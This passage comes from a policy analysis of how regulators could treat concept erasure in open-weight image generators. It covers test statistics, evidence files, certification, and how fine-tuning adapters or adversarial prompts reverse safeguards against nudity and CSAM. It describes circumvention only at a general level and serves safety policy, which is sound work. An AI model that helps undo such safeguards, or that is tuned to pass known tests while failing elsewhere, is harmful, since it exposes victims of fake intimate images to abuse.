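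Checking the images with a classifier does not make an illegal test legal, because making such an image is an offence whether or not anyone looks at it. Classifiers also make mistakes, as the detectors did in the study by Creţu and colleagues, so a report that software found no failures needs to include how often the software misses them.

Lawful tests can produce illegal images by accident. The Tech Coalition advises companies to decide beforehand how they will respond, and says they must report such images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) or the relevant authority. The group has created a standard form for telling investigators that an image came from a test and has no suspect or victim in the usual sense.

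### What a clean result means

Suppose a tester makes 3,000 pictures and finds nothing wrong with any of them. The model may never fail, or it may fail so rarely that the tester happened not to see it. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all come out clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual way to set an upper limit on p is to find the failure rate at which a completely clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

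p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound. With 3,000 clean pictures, the bound is 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. A model that fails once in every 1,000 attempts still has about a 5% chance of passing this test, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At that failure rate, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 failures.

Testing more pictures lowers the bound, but slowly. A tester would need three million clean pictures to lower it to one in a million. At five seconds per picture, a single computer would take almost six months to make them, compared with a little over four hours for 3,000.

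One bad picture in 3,000 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%, and three raise it to about 0.26%. The number of attempts matters as much as the number of failures. Tech Coalition gives the example of 500 harmful pictures, which would be 50% of 1,000 attempts but 0.005% of ten million.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and fairly represent the kind of input under test. A tester could make 3,000 pictures by running 30 prompts 100 times each. If the model tends to fail on particular prompts, the tester has effectively checked only 30 cases, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. The formula does not apply to expert red-teamers' results either, because they choose each attempt based on the last one. They are good at discovering new weaknesses, but Tech Coalition notes that manual testing generally isn't meant to be statistically representative.

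An imperfect classifier raises the bound further. If it catches only 80% of failures, a clean result from 3,000 pictures gives a bound of 0.1% / 0.8, or 0.125%. To make this adjustment, the tester needs to know how often the classifier misses failures, and measuring that for CSAM would itself require illegal images.

The bound applies only to the kinds of input tested and to unaltered weights. A clean result from ordinary prompts sets no limit on the failure rate with adversarial prompts or learned inputs, and anyone who fine-tunes the model has different weights with an unknown failure rate. More attempts of the same kind cannot extend the bound to these cases, or to CSAM if the test covered only adult nudity.

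### What a regulator could ask to see

These limits suggest what a useful file of evidence would contain. The EU's new ban comes closest to requiring such a file, because developers must demonstrate that their safeguards work, but it does not prescribe a specific document. In the table below, "proposal" marks details that a regulator could reasonably request but that the ban and its recitals do not specify.

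| Item | What the file would contain | Does EU law already ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights tested | Hashes of the released file and of the version before erasure | In part: safeguards must work for the specific system. The hashes are a proposal |
| Inputs covered | Each kind of prompt, uploaded picture or other input, how the tester chose them, and any lawful stand-ins | In part: developers must consider known and foreseeable misuse. The full list is a proposal |
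| Residual rates | Failures, attempts and the upper bound for each kind of input | In part: developers must show a sufficient reduction. The statistics are a proposal |
| Tests after fine-tuning | Results with existing adapters and after fixed amounts of further training | In part: developers must consider easy circumvention. Tests of longer retraining are a proposal |
| Independent tester | Who ran the tests, who paid and what access they had | No: proposal |
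| Date for retesting | A fixed date, and events that would bring it forward | No: proposal. The law does ask developers to correct misuse that people observe or report |

Britain does not require such a file, but a developer accused of supplying a generator of fake intimate images could use one to help prove that it had taken all reasonable steps.

The hashes would let a regulator confirm that the developer tested the same file it published, and identify the earlier version used to calculate any claimed percentage reduction. An independent tester should keep some prompts secret, because a developer who knows them all can adjust the erasure until the model passes.

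Tests after fine-tuning need a fixed limit on training, since no open-weight model is known to resist an unlimited amount. A tester could try the most popular adapters, then an hour of training and then a full day, using harmless pictures in some runs and lawful adult nudity in others. The harmless runs would show whether an ordinary user might remove the safeguard by accident, and the nudity runs would measure how much work it takes to remove it deliberately.

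Suppose a tester for Cedar, the invented company that filtered its training data and then used erasure, makes 3,000 pictures under each of four conditions and counts those with adult nudity. Ordinary prompts produce none (a rate below about 0.1%), adversarial prompts produce 60 (2%), existing adapters produce 90 (3%) and a day of retraining produces 2,400 (80%). Cedar could fairly tell a regulator that casual users will rarely see nudity, but not that the model is incapable of producing it. It would need other evidence for any claim about CSAM.

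If Cedar published the whole file, abusers could use it to find the weakest points. The regulator could keep the prompts and training details confidential and publish only the rates, the number of attempts and a general description of the tests. Other researchers could not repeat the exact tests, but they could test the released weights with their own inputs.

Testers should repeat their tests for every new version of the model, and whenever a new adapter or published attack casts doubt on the earlier results. The Tech Coalition recommends repeating tests when a model or product changes materially, and using misuse found after release to design the next round. Testers may well find more failures in that round because they have improved, so a regulator who compares only the totals could punish the developer that searched hardest for failures.

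## Three ways a regulator could treat erasure

Even with full test results, a regulator still has to decide how much erasure should count toward compliance. It could protect any developer whose model passes a set test after erasure, weigh erasure alongside the developer's other precautions, or give no credit for it. The EU's safeguard test is closest to the second option, but the European Commission is still taking comments on how to apply it. The British and American laws do not mention erasure.

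The choice would matter to Birch, the hypothetical company. Its model produced nudity in 1% of attempts until a stranger uploaded an adapter that raised the rate to 80%.

| Rule | What would decide a complaint against Birch | What a host could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Whether Birch's model had passed the set test | The model's certificate |
| One factor in reasonable care | Whether Birch should have foreseen the adapter, and what else it did | Its own assessment, with Birch's test results as part of the evidence |
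| No credit | Birch's other precautions, such as data filtering and its response to reports | Nothing Birch had erased |

### Certified erasure as a safe harbour

Under a safe harbour, a regulator or an approved laboratory would publish a set of tests and a maximum residual rate. A developer whose model passed would receive a certificate for that exact weights file and would not be liable if users later altered the file.

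A volunteer team would then only need to run a test before release to find out whether it was safe to publish. Companies would also have a commercial reason to invest in better erasure. At present, a company that spends a year making its erasure harder to reverse cannot tell how much legal protection the work will bring.

A clear limit on liability would also help open release survive. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups, argues that developers should not be liable merely because someone can jailbreak, adapt or misuse a general-purpose system. It also warns that a broad ban could lead to excessive filtering, which would harm sex workers, consenting adults and people looking for sexual health information. EDRi does not propose certificates, and they would address its concern about liability but not the one about filtering. If the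 test just counted nude pictures, the easiest way to pass would be to erase all nudity, including lawful nudity.

The certificate would need an agreed standard. Thorn has led work on a possible one at the IEEE, an engineering standards body. According to Portnoff and Simpson, the working group voted in September 2025 to put its draft to a ballot. The draft covers child safety from development through to maintenance, so a certificate based on it would reward more than erasure. But the draft is a recommended practice, and a company can follow good procedures and still release a model that fails after a little retraining.

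Any fixed test would also become outdated, and Kale, Portnoff and colleagues warn in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that this happens quickly as offenders develop new strategies. With most products, a regulator can order a recall when a fault is discovered. But if an image generator were certified in 2027 and researchers found an easy way around its erasure in 2028, withdrawing the certificate would not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

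Developers could also tailor their erasure to the test. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) presents an "auditing-aware" method and evaluates it with public prompts, a public nudity detector and published attacks. Such work could make erasure easier to verify. But a company that needed a certificate would have an incentive to train its model against the same public tests, and the model might then pass those tests but fail elsewhere.

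#### Why removal does not guarantee the output

It is also unclear what a laboratory could truthfully certify. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removal and suppression. Removal means that particular training data no longer influence the weights, which for today's image generators generally requires taking the data out and training a new model. Suppression makes a kind of output less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model can never produce it. Concept erasure, which edits an already trained model, is suppression in this sense.

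Even complete removal would not guarantee that a model can't produce the content, because models generalise from the remaining data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include personal photographs of him, such as snapshots from Disney World, and the model can still draw a close likeness. Its developers could have removed those photographs too, and then other cartoon mice, but each further step would have removed some of the model's harmless abilities.

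The combination problem, in which a model merges lawful pictures of children and of adults, has the same cause. Bogen and colleagues add that a prompt can reintroduce information a developer removed. An uploaded photograph can do the same in an image generator.

Kale and colleagues object that erasure offers only probabilistic guarantees. They argue that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) requires exact unlearning, which would guarantee that abuse images in the training data had no effect on what the model produces. Victims shown in those images have good reason to want that guarantee, whatever else the model can do. But if Bogen and colleagues are right, a model that met this requirement might still produce new abuse images by combining what it learned from lawful images.

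A laboratory could therefore certify how often a model failed specified tests, but not that the model had lost the ability to produce the erased content. A regulator that granted immunity based on such a certificate would be treating results for some inputs as if they covered all inputs. Unless the tests included retraining the model, erasure that someone could reverse in minutes would get the same protection as erasure that took a week to reverse.

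A mistaken certificate would harm victims most. If a man used Birch's model and the adapter to make a nude picture of a colleague, she would have no claim against Birch. She could pursue the man, if she knew who he was, and the adapter's maker, who might be anonymous. Hosts could check models quickly by comparing a file's hash with a register of certified models. But fine-tuning changes the hash, so the certificate would not cover the many variants that members upload.

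A narrower safe harbour would reduce these problems. The certificate could expire after a year, cover only the inputs and amount of retraining the laboratory had tested, and offer no protection to a developer who ignored later misuse. Each limit would help victims but reduce the certainty that makes a safe harbour attractive to developers.

### Erasure as one factor in reasonable care

Because no method can guarantee what a model will produce, Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators decide what counts as reasonable best efforts in each area of law. A company that met this standard would not face a massive fine just because its model still produced something close to the unwanted content.

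This approach suits a developer that uses several safeguards, as the invented company Cedar did. Portnoff and Simpson argue that companies should give open-weight models the same safeguards as closed ones, including cleaned training data, a way for users to report problems and documented tests for misuse. They also want companies to fund research on safeguards that can withstand later tampering. A regulator could give credit for good erasure combined with such safeguards, give much less for erasure alone, and adjust both amounts as new evidence appears.

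AlgorithmWatch took a similar position in April 2026, before the EU had agreed on its ban. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue that providers should be liable only if they failed to put adequate safeguards in place, because no provider can completely rule out circumvention. They would hold liable anyone who builds a new application on a model and removes its safeguards, and would apply the ban to the new system.

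Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want safeguards to be as stringent as possible and want providers to test them regularly. They would exempt systems whose safeguards take "considerable effort" to bypass, but a model that someone can retrain in minutes on a home computer would hardly qualify. They want protection at the prompt as well as in the model, though users of an open-weight model can leave out a prompt filter.

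Transferring liability to whoever removed the safeguards works best if that person can be found. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* describes how some nudifying apps it reported to platforms reappeared soon after being removed. If the maker of an adapter is equally hard to trace, a victim may have a good claim but nobody to bring it against.

The main objection to a reasonable-care rule is its uncertainty. Regulators usually investigate after someone has been harmed, when the weakness that allowed the harm may look obvious. They would need to ask what the developer could have known at release, and both sides would need experts to reconstruct what research had shown by then. Large companies can afford experts, outside testers and careful records, but Kale and colleagues note that hobbyists who build on other people's models may lack the resources,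 incentives or oversight to maintain safeguards.

A volunteer's model can do as much harm as a company's, which is a reason not to demand less of small developers. EDRi objects to using a company's size as a proxy for risk in other parts of the AI Act. It argues that support should help smaller developers meet their duties without lowering the protection for the public. For image generators, a regulator could offer standard tests and free laboratory time.

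A host would still have its own duty of care, including over adapters that reverse the erasure. Portnoff and Simpson write that model-sharing sites do not consistently evaluate uploads before listing them, so this duty would mean new work for many hosts. Campaigners' proposals do not always cover every party. The Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* quotes a call for a "statutory duty of care" on generative AI services, which might not apply to a developer that only publishes files.

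#### The comparison with data security law

Data security law already works much this way. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it with measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and how likely and serious the harm would be. The article mentions encryption and regular testing, but does not prescribe the same measures for every organisation. An approved certificate can help an organisation show that it complied, but does not make it immune.

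The EU's Court of Justice interpreted these rules in a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax authority that exposed the data of millions of people. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate. It also held that, to avoid paying compensation for a breach caused by a third party, the organisation has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage. AlgorithmWatch's proposal would be more generous to developers whose safeguards others remove.

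Under a similar rule, Birch would not lose its case simply because a stranger had reversed the erasure. It would have to show that its precautions were appropriate, which would be difficult because it never tested the model with adapters. Placing the burden of proof on Birch would help victims, since Birch has the test records and the model from before erasure.

The comparison with a bank fails because an open-weight developer gives the whole model to everyone, including the people it wants to stop, and cannot repair their copies. A bank that discovers a weakness can repair its own servers, and most of its security exists to keep outsiders out.

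A lost laptop with properly encrypted data is a closer comparison. Whoever finds it has the files but cannot read them, so the GDPR does not normally require the organisation to notify the people concerned. Strong encryption justifies this exemption because decoding the data without the key would take impractically long. No known erasure method gives comparable protection, and short retraining has often brought erased content back.

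Another difference is that a bank can hire specialists to attack its systems and see whether they can reach the data, but a developer in Britain cannot yet lawfully test whether its model produces CSAM.

Regulators could still borrow the burden of proof and the duty to keep up with research. But they should not assume that the best available erasure is good enough, even though the best available encryption usually is. If a model remains dangerous after that erasure, reasonable care may mean not publishing its weights.

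### No credit for erasure

A regulator could instead ignore erasure because anyone with a copy of the model can alter it. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) calls for mandatory tests before release to ensure that AI systems "cannot be adapted to generate CSAM". If the IWF means this literally, probably no capable open image generator could meet the demand, however thoroughly its developer had erased nudity.

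Evidence about committed offenders supports this strict view. IWF analysts report that some dark-web threads for sharing models have attracted tens of thousands of views. They believe that many more altered models exist than they can see, because offenders keep them on offline devices or share them over encrypted networks. Kale and colleagues add that offenders train adapters at home with graphical software that requires no coding.

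Only one person has to undo the erasure, because others can download the adapter that restores the content. If making the adapter takes ten hours and 10,000 people download it, the work averages 3.6 seconds per user. A regulator that gave credit for the ten hours would be measuring an obstacle that nearly all of those users never faced.

Denying credit would also prevent companies from using erasure to justify releasing a model they should have kept private. But by the same reasoning, a regulator would have to deny credit for data filtering, because fine-tuning can add the missing content to a filtered model. If a regulator ignored every safeguard that a user could reverse, the only precaution left inside the model would be making it unable to depict people convincingly, and enough training might undo even that. The rule would come close to banning open release, which EDRi wants to avoid.

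A milder version would allow open release and judge developers on other safety steps, such as answering reports and helping hosts find abusive adapters. Developers would have little legal reason to erase anything, especially if erasure made lawful pictures worse. Hosts could not use a developer's erasure to excuse their own weak checks. But victims would lose whatever protection erasure gives against people who never alter a model.

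#### How much abuse extra effort could prevent

The usual reply is that a safeguard can prevent some abuse even if it doesn't stop every abuser. The IWF accepts this in the same set of proposals, where it asks developers to build in protections that make abuse technically more difficult.

European law has accepted imperfect barriers before. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling on Google's duty to remove certain search results about a person. The Court of Justice required measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching the links through a search for that person's name. The pages could stay online, and a determined person could still find them. However, Google runs its own search engine and can strengthen the barrier later.

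The amount of abuse that extra effort would prevent depends on how many people use models without modifying them. No reliable figure exists for the share of abuse imagery that comes from unmodified tools, but many abusers seem to have little technical skill. The IWF describes a case in Spain in which 20 girls came forward as victims of nudifying apps, and 11 boys had helped to make or spread the pictures. In South Korea's deepfake crisis of 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Few of these young people are likely to have retrained a model, although the people who ran the apps may have.

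In the AI Forensics audit, seven of nine image-editing models complied with a plain request. This is more direct evidence that much current abuse could come from unmodified models. But the audit does not show how many people would give up if those models stopped complying, because people now have no reason to try anything harder.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a small number of open-weight models are becoming the dominant tools for making sexual videos. It links misuse to developers who train realistic video models without effectively filtering out sexual content, and to hosts that do not actively look for abusive models. If well-protected models were easy to alter, users would have less reason to concentrate on a few. Differences in quality could explain some of this pattern, though, and the pattern also suggests that people blocked by one model will look for another.

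The benefit of one developer's erasure depends heavily on what other developers and hosts do, because people can switch to unprotected models. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a particular model to make fake nude images of someone, and 600 of them would never alter the model. Ignoring the few who succeed anyway, erasure stops those 600 from using that model this way. If half of them switch to an unprotected model, erasure prevents abuse by 300 people. If hosts restrict unprotected models and only a tenth switch, it prevents abuse by 540.

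Extra effort is least likely to deter the operator of a nudifying app, who can undo the erasure once and sell the results to thousands of customers. Such businesses advertise directly to people with a target in mind. Shultz and colleagues found 22 members of the European Parliament on "gateway" sites, which placed links to nudifying tools beside the politicians' biographies, portraits or social media accounts. The researchers recommend due-diligence duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars, which can make it harder for an operator to reach customers or take their money, whatever model the app uses.
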